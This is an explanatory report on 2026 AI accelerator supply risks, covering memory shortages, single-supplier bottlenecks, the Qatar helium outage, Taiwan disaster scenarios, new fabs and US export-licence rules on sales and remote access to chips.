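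Forecasts of packaging capacity vary widely. Epoch AI's sources expected 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. The bank Mizuho raised its forecast for the year from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). For 2027, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000. The equipment alone takes seven to nine months to arrive, so TSMC has to order it well before extra demand is certain.

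### Why ordinary memory became scarce too

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation, HBM4, according to Chiam and colleagues. HBM dies need space for the vertical connections, and stacking adds chances of failure.

If a memory maker moves 12 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, they yield only as much memory capacity as 4 wafers of ordinary DRAM, or 3 with HBM4. Making more HBM can therefore reduce a factory's total memory output, even when every machine is busy.

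The effects extend to the PC and smartphone markets. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that the average price of a 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs, rose 363% in the year to September 2026. They also cite a forecast by the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments would fall 16.7% in 2026.

HBM isn't the only cause. AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM, and IDC (2026) says the main producers have deliberately limited growth in volume to protect their profits. The price rise has also weakened the reason to favour HBM. By March 2026, margins on ordinary DRAM were close to those on HBM or even higher, according to Chiam and colleagues. Accelerator makers may therefore have to pay memory companies more to use additional wafers for HBM, which would leave even less memory for PCs and phones.

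### How long the memory shortage could last

In October 2026, SK Hynix forecast that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). A year earlier, it had expected HBM supply to stay tight only through 2027 (The Asia Business Daily, 2025, *SK Hynix*). The company attributes the shortage to how difficult advanced memory is to make and how long new factories take to build.

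SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including the main cloud companies, for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually run for five years, and the price follows the market within a range agreed in advance, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Customers also pay deposits, Kwon and Park (2026) report for iNews24 in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

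SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but this includes orders still under negotiation. It also said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Buyers in a shortage often request more than they need, hoping to get enough, so some of this demand could disappear when supply improves. SK Hynix also benefits when customers believe the shortage will last, because it encourages them to sign long contracts at high prices. Its operating profit reached 80% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

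Other forecasters expect relief sooner. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, predicts that the gap will narrow significantly in 2027 and that the market could shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, names 2028 as the likely turning point, when a group of new factories increases production. IDC expects shortages in important parts of the market to continue beyond 2027. These forecasts depend heavily on how much the cloud companies will spend on AI, which nobody can know several years ahead.

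The memory industry has a history of shortages that turn into gluts. A new factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. Companies tend to start building when prices are high, so several factories can open at once after demand has weakened. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*.

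SK Hynix is trying to limit this risk by constructing new factory buildings early but opening the cleanrooms in stages and installing machines only as demand appears. The long-term contracts also move some of the risk to customers. Investors remain worried, and in late October the company's shares were down just over half from their mid-year peak, despite its record profit. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut their spending on AI infrastructure.

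A memory glut would make accelerators cheaper to build and help buyers who have no long-term contract. Customers with contracts would gain less, because their prices can fall only to the bottom of the agreed range. If memory makers then cancelled new factories to stop their losses, the next rise in demand could bring another shortage within a few years.

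## How a lost supplier, material or region stops production

The memory shortage comes from factories that are running normally but can't expand fast enough. Supply can also fall suddenly when a war, an earthquake or an export ban cuts off something chipmakers depend on. The damage depends on how much supply is lost, how long it takes to replace, and how much stock the factories hold. A supplier's market share alone is a poor guide to the damage. In 2026 the world lost about 30% of its helium supply, which chipmakers can't do without, yet chip production kept growing.

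### Steps with one or a few suppliers

The finest patterns on an advanced logic die require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Each machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, turning them into a hot plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and is ASML's only source. ASML says EUV took 17 years and more than €6 billion to develop. ASML's former rivals, Nikon and Canon, dropped out.

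If ASML or Zeiss stopped work, chipmakers could keep using their existing machines until parts wore out. The stoppage would mainly delay new factories. A short stoppage may do little harm. A fire at ASML's Berlin plant in January 2022 damaged an area that made parts for EUV machines, but the company rearranged its work and avoided a significant loss of output.

Losing TSMC would cut production immediately. The company makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026). It also controls roughly 90% of advanced packaging capacity, according to the trade credit insurer Atradius, cited in GTR's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain*. Moving a design to Samsung or Intel usually takes more than a year, because engineers fit each design to one foundry's transistors and wiring rules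 and would have to redo much of that work and test new samples.

Some of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain are cheap materials. The substrate under an accelerator has thin insulating layers between its wiring, and most makers of advanced substrates form these layers from a film made by Ajinomoto, a Japanese food and chemicals company. Industry estimates usually put its share above 95%. Another film might expand differently when the chip heats up and crack the connections, so substrate makers must spend months testing any replacement before using it.

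### Chinese minerals and export rules

China produced about 99% of the world's primary gallium and around 60% of the world's germanium in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. The International Energy Agency estimates that China also refines roughly 90% of rare earths.

Gallium, germanium and rare earths matter less directly than helium does, because an accelerator's logic die is mostly silicon. Gallium goes into some power converters and into the lasers that send data between racks. Chipmakers add small amounts of germanium to transistors, and cable makers add it to optical fibre. Rare earths go into polishing compounds and into the magnets that move parts inside chipmaking machines. A chip factory might therefore run for a while without new supplies of these materials, but its equipment suppliers and data-centre builders would have trouble.

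China has tightened and relaxed its export rules several times:

- August 2023: exporters of gallium and germanium need a licence.
- December 2024: China bans sales of both to the United States.
- April 2025: exporters of seven rare earths need a licence.
- October 2025: China announces licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese material. It plans case-by-case review of uses in advanced chips.
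- November 2025: after talks with the United States, China suspends the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States until 27 November 2026.

The suspensions left the licensing rules of August 2023 and April 2025 in place. They also gave buyers no assurance about deliveries in 2027.

Losing a material's near-monopoly supplier doesn't always cause a large economic loss. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. The estimate covers only the United States, but it suggests that a shortage of these metals would cost far less than the loss of finished chips.

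A shortage of cheap chips can also threaten production. In late 2025, a dispute over the ownership of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of basic chips, stopped the company's exports from China. An Atradius economist quoted by GTR said European carmakers came within weeks of halting production.

### The helium shock of 2026

Natural gas companies collect helium as a by-product. During etching, chipmakers blow helium over the back of the wafer to carry heat away and keep the temperature even (Chan, 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). They also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers and to carry reactive chemicals. Qatar produced about 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of the world total, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

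The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Iran first struck Ras Laffan, the site of Qatar's helium plants, that same day according to Tom's Hardware, or on 2 March according to *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026). Qatar had stopped production by 2 March and then declared force majeure, a notice that events outside its control prevented it from meeting its contracts.

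Qatar's state gas company estimated that damage from further strikes on 18 and 19 March would take years to repair and would cut its yearly helium exports by 14%. The immediate loss was much larger, about 30% of world supply, because the plants had shut down and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

A lack of shipping containers made the first weeks harder. Helium travels as a very cold liquid in insulated containers, which hold it for 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes through safety valves. About 200 of these containers, which cost around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East, according to the consultant Phil Kornbluth. Other producers therefore had few empty containers to fill, even if they had gas to sell.

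South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, and several reports called it the most exposed country. Taiwan may have depended on Qatar even more. It bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases there, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Rare gases include more than helium, so the two shares aren't exactly comparable. Japan was less exposed because it bought about half of its helium from the United States.

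Besides helium, South Korea was worried about bromine, another chipmaking material, because it buys 90% of its imported bromine from Israel. The government began reviewing 14 types of material and equipment that depended on the Middle East, according to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

### How long stocks last

Estimates of chipmakers' helium stocks varied widely. TSMC had more than two months' supply, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited by TrendForce, while Firstpost reported four to six months for Samsung and SK Hynix. A consultant told the New York Times that chipmakers could store only about six weeks' worth. Containers hold liquid helium for only about 45 days, so the credit rating agency Moody's thought the longer estimates probably included gas that suppliers had promised but not yet delivered, according to SupplyChainBrain's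 *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others*.

A simple formula shows how long a stock lasts when some deliveries continue:

time to stoppage = stock ÷ (use − remaining supply)

Suppose a factory uses 100 units of helium a day and has 7,500 units in stock, enough for 75 days without deliveries. It then loses 65% of its deliveries, close to the share of South Korea's helium that comes from Qatar. It still receives 35 units a day, so it takes 65 from stock and can run for 7,500 ÷ 65, or about 115 days. Counting from 2 March, it would run out on 25 June. The real date would be a few weeks later, because helium already at sea kept arriving.

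Recycling reduces how much fresh helium the factory needs. In the table, the factory starts recycling during the crisis, with the same stock and the same 35 units arriving each day.

| Share recycled | Fresh helium needed per day | Taken from stock per day | Time to stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 65 | 115 days |
| 20% | 80 | 45 | 167 days |
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 500 days |
| 65% | 35 | 0 | No stoppage |

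A factory that already recycled before the crisis may gain less from recycling. If it uses 100 units a day and normally recycles 80%, it buys only 20, and losing 65% of its deliveries leaves it with 7. It must then take the other 13 from its stock each day. A stock worth 75 days of purchases is 1,500 units, which lasts 115 days, the same as for a factory with no recycling. The factory can still gain time by recycling more. At 90%, it would need only 3 units a day from the same stock, which would last 500 days.

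The big chipmakers were already recovering helium at close to these levels. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reports that TSMC recovers 80–90% of its helium. A stock figure in days is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says whether it counts days of use or days of purchases.

The formula leaves out any new supply a factory finds and assumes the factory runs normally until the last unit is gone. In a real shortage, managers would probably cut their least profitable products first. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics expected them to favour AI chips, which would have protected accelerators at the expense of phones and PCs.

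### Which forecasts held up

Many early forecasts were alarming. EMSNow's headline put the chip supply chain on a "two-week clock", and Tom's Hardware reported in March that the shortage would affect factories within weeks. On 9 June, Kara wrote that East Asian factories had almost used up their 60-to-90-day reserves. She predicted that some consumer chips would take more than a year to arrive and that finished accelerators would probably run short within 3 to 12 months.

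Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, had predicted in March that chip sales would barely be affected. In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (2026), he looked at nine earlier disasters, including one that removed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the twelve months after these disasters, chip sales averaged slightly above their five-year moving average. Oxford Economics, in *chip sector has enough helium for now*, also expected no severe disruption.

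Hutcheson was right about 2026. On 25 June, the day the factory in the example would have run out, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that Infineon and STMicroelectronics had seen no effect on production and that TSMC expected no significant effect. Third-quarter shipments of blank silicon wafers were 13.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). In November, a chemistry professor who follows the helium market told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any plant shutting down (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

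Wafer shipments are better evidence of chip production than sales are. Chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, up 24.1% from the second (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*), but much of that increase could reflect higher memory prices. Wafer shipments could overstate production if a few companies stockpiled wafers, though chipmakers running out of helium would have had little reason to do so. Spending on chipmaking equipment rose 45% in a year, according to the industry association SEMI (2026), which shows that chipmakers were also preparing to expand.

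Kara's forecast for accelerators runs until June 2027, so it could still come true, but there is little sign of it so far. Nvidia was shipping its Vera Rubin racks in volume by December. Accelerators are scarce, but they were already scarce before the war.

There may simply have been enough helium left for chipmakers, although Hutcheson credits the industry's supply-chain managers. According to Moody's, the world produced about 184 million cubic metres of helium in 2025 and needed about 170 million. Losing Qatar's 63 million left 121 million, 29% less than the world needed. Chipmakers use about a quarter of all helium, or roughly 43 million cubic metres, so the remaining supply was almost three times what they needed.

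Chipmakers were also able to get helium. Gas suppliers prioritize chipmakers and hospitals in a shortage, and chipmakers can absorb price increases that balloon sellers and many other users can't. Helium makes up only about 0.5–1% of the cost of making chips, according to the rating agency Fitch, so tripling its price would raise production costs by just 1–2%.

Suppliers can stockpile helium on a large scale as gas in underground salt caverns, although Kara's argument that nobody can do this is true of liquid helium in containers. Linde's new cavern in Texas can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet, or about 85 million cubic metres. If full, it would supply every chipmaker for around two years.

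The shortage still caused problems. In spring 2026 GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected it to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of the year. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American company, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. Kara reported that some large hard drives, which contain helium, had become 20–50% more expensive. Helium may explain only part of the increase, because hard-drive prices were already rising quickly before the war.

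The 2026 case is also weak evidence about a worse disaster. Chipmakers had a surplus to draw on, a large alternative producer and other users to outbid. None of these would help if the missing product were TSMC's wafers. Hutcheson's nine disasters are similarly limited as evidence, since none of them removed most of the world's supply of advanced logic chips. His method may also understate the damage, because a moving average centred on a disaster includes the months after it, so a fall in sales would pull down the average as well.

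The response to the shortage made Taiwan, South Korea and Japan newly dependent on the United States, which by July had become their main source of helium and similar gases, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Russia restricted helium exports in April and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. The United States produced 43% of the world's helium in 2025, but its extraction plants are at capacity and new ones take years to build, according to *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors* (McDermott and St. John, 2026). A long outage at US plants would leave Asian chipmakers with fewer alternatives than they had in March.

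### What a blockade or earthquake in Taiwan would cost

A blockade of Taiwan would halt exports of accelerators, including finished ones, on its first day. It would also threaten the power supply, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and generates close to half of its electricity from gas. Government rules require a reserve of liquefied natural gas that, without deliveries, would last about 11 days at normal use, or about 22 if the government halved consumption. Other fuels would last longer, and officials could give chip factories priority, but only by cutting power to other users.

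Three estimates of the economic damage differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries make nothing for a year | About $490 billion in lost revenue for electronics makers |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | A blockade stops Taiwan's trade, with no sanctions or military response | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
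| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | A blockade, with higher trade barriers between China and the West and a financial shock | About 5% of world GDP in the first year |

The first estimate covers only one industry's sales and predates the AI boom, so it is probably too low now. Boston Consulting Group also calculated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Rhodium's figure includes up to $1.6 trillion of yearly revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips, but revenue "at risk" isn't the same as lost GDP, because some companies would find substitutes or catch up later. Bloomberg's 5% would be roughly $5 trillion, much of it from an assumed break in trade with China that could be more or less severe in practice. Bloomberg estimated a loss of about $10 trillion for a full war.

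None of the three gives an estimate of how many accelerators would be missing. If TSMC's 90% shares are about right, the world would lose most of its new supply of leading accelerators. Those already in data centres would keep running, so a hospital that rents a few might first notice higher prices. A developer waiting for 100,000 new ones would have to stop expanding.

Earthquakes are more common than blockades, and chipmakers have more experience with them. Shaking can stop machines, break glass parts in furnaces and ruin partly finished wafers. In April 2024, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake hit Taiwan's east coast. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines ready again within 10 hours and estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance. A weaker earthquake in January 2025, of magnitude 6.4, cost TSMC NT$5.3 billion because it struck closer to the factories in Tainan.

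Both losses were tiny compared with TSMC's 2025 revenue of about $122 billion. A much worse event could stop the whole company for a month and ruin every wafer in production. An advanced wafer takes around three months to make, so nothing would come out for another three months after the restart. TSMC would lose four months of output, worth about $40 billion at 2025 sales. This case is extreme because TSMC's factories are in several cities, and one earthquake would be unlikely to hit them all equally. Customers would lose more than TSMC, since a server can't ship without its chips.

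### New factories outside Taiwan

The most direct remedy is to make advanced chips in other places. Four large projects are under way.

| Company and site | Planned cost | Dates | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $165 billion | First plant began volume production in late 2024; second due in the third quarter of 2027 | Depends on packaging in Taiwan |
| Intel, Arizona | About $32 billion | Began making its 18A process in volume in 2025 | Few large outside customers |
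| Samsung, Texas | About $37 billion | Start planned for 2026 | Has to win customers from TSMC |
| Rapidus, Japan | About ¥5 trillion | Volume production planned for 2027 | No record of making chips in volume |

TSMC's Arizona site is the least risky option for accelerator designers because they can keep their existing TSMC designs. TSMC expects to have about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer processes there once all the planned plants are open. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more. This insurance adds little to the total cost of an accelerator, because the logic die is a small part of it.

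Arizona's fabs don't yet provide much protection, however. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there, but it still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby and planned to start production in early 2028. TSMC also plans to build packaging plants in Arizona. Until enough of this capacity opens, a blockade of Taiwan would also prevent Arizona's wafers from being made into finished chips.

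Using Intel or Samsung as a second foundry would reduce dependence on TSMC itself. Intel already offers advanced packaging as well as logic, and Samsung makes HBM. In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Samsung's Texas plant. But a chip designer has to choose a second foundry well before a crisis and pay for two versions of the chip. Many companies won't do this while TSMC offers better yields or faster transistors.

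Rapidus made its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025. Making large dies with few defects is much harder, and the company needs customers willing to wait while it learns how. A plant in Hokkaido would also be exposed to earthquakes, though a single earthquake wouldn't hit both Hokkaido and Taiwan.

All four companies would still depend on ASML for machines and mostly on Ajinomoto for film. New factories spread the risk from a disaster in one region but do little to reduce the risk of losing a supplier they all share.

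### Subsidies and tariffs

Governments subsidise these plants because customers won't usually pay extra for safety that benefits everyone. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. TSMC won $6.6 billion, which is only 4% of its planned spending in Arizona. A tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% of qualifying investment in 2025, probably matters more. A $20 billion plant could receive up to $7 billion if construction begins by the end of 2026. In August 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel, paying mostly with money that the company had been due to receive as grants.

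Public funding doesn't guarantee that a chip factory will be built. Intel planned a €30 billion site in Magdeburg, Germany, with about €10 billion of public support, but cancelled it in July 2025 because Intel had too little demand. That year, the European Court of Auditors said the EU was very unlikely to reach its target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, citing a forecast of 11.7%. The EU's proposed Chips Act 2.0 would add more state aid, along with risk assessments and a system for tracking supply chains, according to GTR.

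Tariffs instead make imports more expensive. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, with exemptions that included chips for American data centres. An agreement with Taiwan that month allowed companies building factories in the United States to import more chips tariff-free during construction.

A 25% tariff would more than cover Su's estimate of the extra cost in Arizona, so it could persuade a designer to order there. But it can't create capacity. While American plants are full, a broad tariff would mostly raise costs for American buyers, and the exemptions suggest that the government wanted to avoid this. Tariffs also change with each trade agreement, while a factory needs customers for well over a decade.

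### Stockpiles

A stockpile can help within days, but only if it already exists when the crisis begins. Congress ordered the sale of the US federal helium reserve in 2013, and the government completed the sale to the gas company Messer in 2024, two years before the war. In October 2026 the Energy Department named helium a critical material, which gives producers better access to federal finance but doesn't refill the reserve.

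Refilling the helium reserve for chipmakers would be fairly cheap. Aris's figures imply that helium cost less than $500 per thousand cubic feet before the war. At such prices, the 43 million cubic metres the chip industry uses each year would cost less than about $760 million, plus purification, transport and storage. Finding somewhere to store the helium would be harder. Petroni and Orru count only three large helium caverns in the world, in Texas, Germany and Russia.

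The United States is also building a mineral stockpile, Project Vault, with about $12 billion of public and private money. Metals such as gallium and germanium are easy to stockpile because they take up little space and don't leak out of storage. A stockpile can cover a temporary export ban while mines and refineries elsewhere expand, but it doesn't replace the need for that new capacity.

Storing finished accelerators is much more expensive. At the November 2026 median rent of $5.45 an hour, leaving an accelerator idle for a year forgoes as much as $47,700 of income, and the hardware becomes outdated in the meantime. Buyers with critical services would do better to run less urgent work on a few spare machines and switch them over in an emergency. Chip designers can also store tested logic dies, which cost far less than complete units, but in 2026 this would help only if memory and packaging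 were available to finish them.

### A second chip vendor

A user can also prepare to run its software on another company's accelerators. This protects the user if one vendor runs out of chips, raises prices or loses its licence to sell in the user's country.

The difficulty of switching to another type of chip depends on how the user wrote its software. Most AI developers work in PyTorch or JAX, programming frameworks that support several kinds of accelerator, so a simple model may need few changes. But developers often get extra speed by writing small programs, called kernels, for one type of chip. They usually write kernels for Nvidia chips in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system. AMD provides a tool that translates much of this code automatically, but engineers still have to fix what it misses and tune the result. Moving to Google's TPUs usually means rewriting the kernels.

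Moving a model to different chips can also introduce errors that don't stop the program. Chips differ in how they round numbers and the order in which they add them, so the model may give slightly different answers. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, reported in September 2025 that three bugs, two of them on its TPU servers, had reduced the quality of Claude's answers over several weeks. Anthropic missed these faults despite its resources, so a hospital should expect to spend more time checking a ported model than moving it.

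Large developers can justify the effort of supporting a second type of chip. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy AMD accelerators needing 6 gigawatts of power, in addition to its Nvidia machines. A university group that rents a few GPUs is usually better off keeping its code in a standard framework and running its most important job on a second type of chip about once a year. The test run gives the group a measured estimate of the time and cost of switching before it has to switch.

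A second vendor provides much less protection against a disaster in Taiwan, because AMD, Google and Amazon rely on TSMC for their leading logic dies, as Nvidia does, and all four buy HBM from the same three companies.

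## How export licences decide who may buy or rent chips

A buyer with enough money and a willing supplier may still need permission from the US government. American export rules apply to accelerators made in Taiwan as well as in the United States, and since November 2026 they also cover some rented chips. A second vendor offers little protection, because the same performance limits apply to Nvidia and AMD.

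### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues the licences. An exporter looks up the chip's classification, which depends mainly on performance, and then checks the destination, the user and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the exporter must apply. BIS consults other departments and then approves the sale, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

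An applicant's chances depend on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under "case-by-case review", it has no default answer, and under a "presumption of approval", it normally grants the licence. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing who needs a licence.

The rules also cover resale between two foreign countries and transfers within one country. A Malaysian company that sells its used accelerators to a company in a neighbouring country may need an American licence, even if neither company has any other connection to the United States.

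Many accelerators made in Taiwan never enter the United States, but American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers foreign goods made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Chip designers use American design software and TSMC uses American machines, so the rule covers practically every leading accelerator. A foundry that ignored it would risk large fines and the loss of equipment it can't easily replace.

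### Measuring a chip's performance

The main measure in the rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives almost the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length stops a maker from changing a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a different number format. If the formats give different results, the highest counts.

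The table uses the makers' published specifications.

| Accelerator | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory, so it can be misleading. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster. It can therefore generate text faster than the H100 for a few users at a time, even though it is much worse for training.

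### The rules up to 2025

The first controls on accelerators for China came in October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), they were meant to keep China from using advanced chips to modernise its military, design weapons and expand surveillance. They covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which it could sell to China without a licence.

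In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by removing the test of connection speed. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, and a second test covered smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre. BIS also extended the requirement beyond China and Macau to dozens of other countries. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. By early 2025, chipmakers had legally shipped over a million accelerators designed for the Chinese market, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*.

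The Biden administration's last major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences worldwide, with broad exemptions for a group of close allies. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the rule's limits in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The largest approved companies could have placed no more than 25% of their AI compute in countries outside the allied group, and less than 7% in any one of those countries. Other approved companies could have bought the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027.

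The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this "AI Diffusion Rule". In April it had begun requiring licences for the H20, but in August it reversed course and agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It moved some sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the MI325X meet both limits, while the B200 exceeds both. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for TPP's failure to measure memory speed, since a chip with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory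 can no longer qualify.

The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Supply. The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- Volume. The total exported to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to American customers of the same product.
- Testing. An independent American laboratory must check a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chips' performance.
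- Users. The buyer can't be a military user or give one remote access. It must screen its cloud customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places.

If Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers since the chip's launch, it may send up to 400,000 to China. As American buyers move to newer chips, US shipments of the H200 slow and the limit for China almost stops rising. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* described China's share as "leftovers" for this reason. Because of the testing condition, chips from Taiwan also pass through the United States, where they can incur the 25% tariff that the government introduced the same month.

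The new policy applied only to users inside China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in its own data centre in Malaysia.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad

Some exporters doubted that they needed a licence for that data centre in Malaysia. BIS had required one since November 2023 for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

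BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Exporters must therefore check who owns a customer as well as where it is located. BIS allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using and repairing the chips they already had, but didn't define the term. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unknown how many chips went to Chinese-owned firms abroad during the year of uncertainty.

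The guidance covered companies that obtained the chips themselves. A Chinese company could still rent them from somebody else.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips that they couldn't import. INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia, and Tencent arranged to use 15,000 through a Japanese provider, according to *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) by Introl, a company that installs AI hardware. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control such rentals.

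The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted under its existing powers, without asking for public comment first. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but BIS may revise it after receiving comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

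A supplier now needs a licence for controlled accelerators, or servers containing them, if it knows that both of these conditions hold:

1. The chips will go into a data centre that provides compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere in the world.
2. The compute provided to those companies exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total.

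In export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or 333 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be almost seven times the threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would need about eight months to train the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Each H800 has the same TPP as an H100, so together they would be 2.7 times the threshold.

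An operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing chips between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance work and copy data over a network so that they function as one. Suppose an operator in Singapore rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, they provide 15.8 million together and the arrangement needs a licence.

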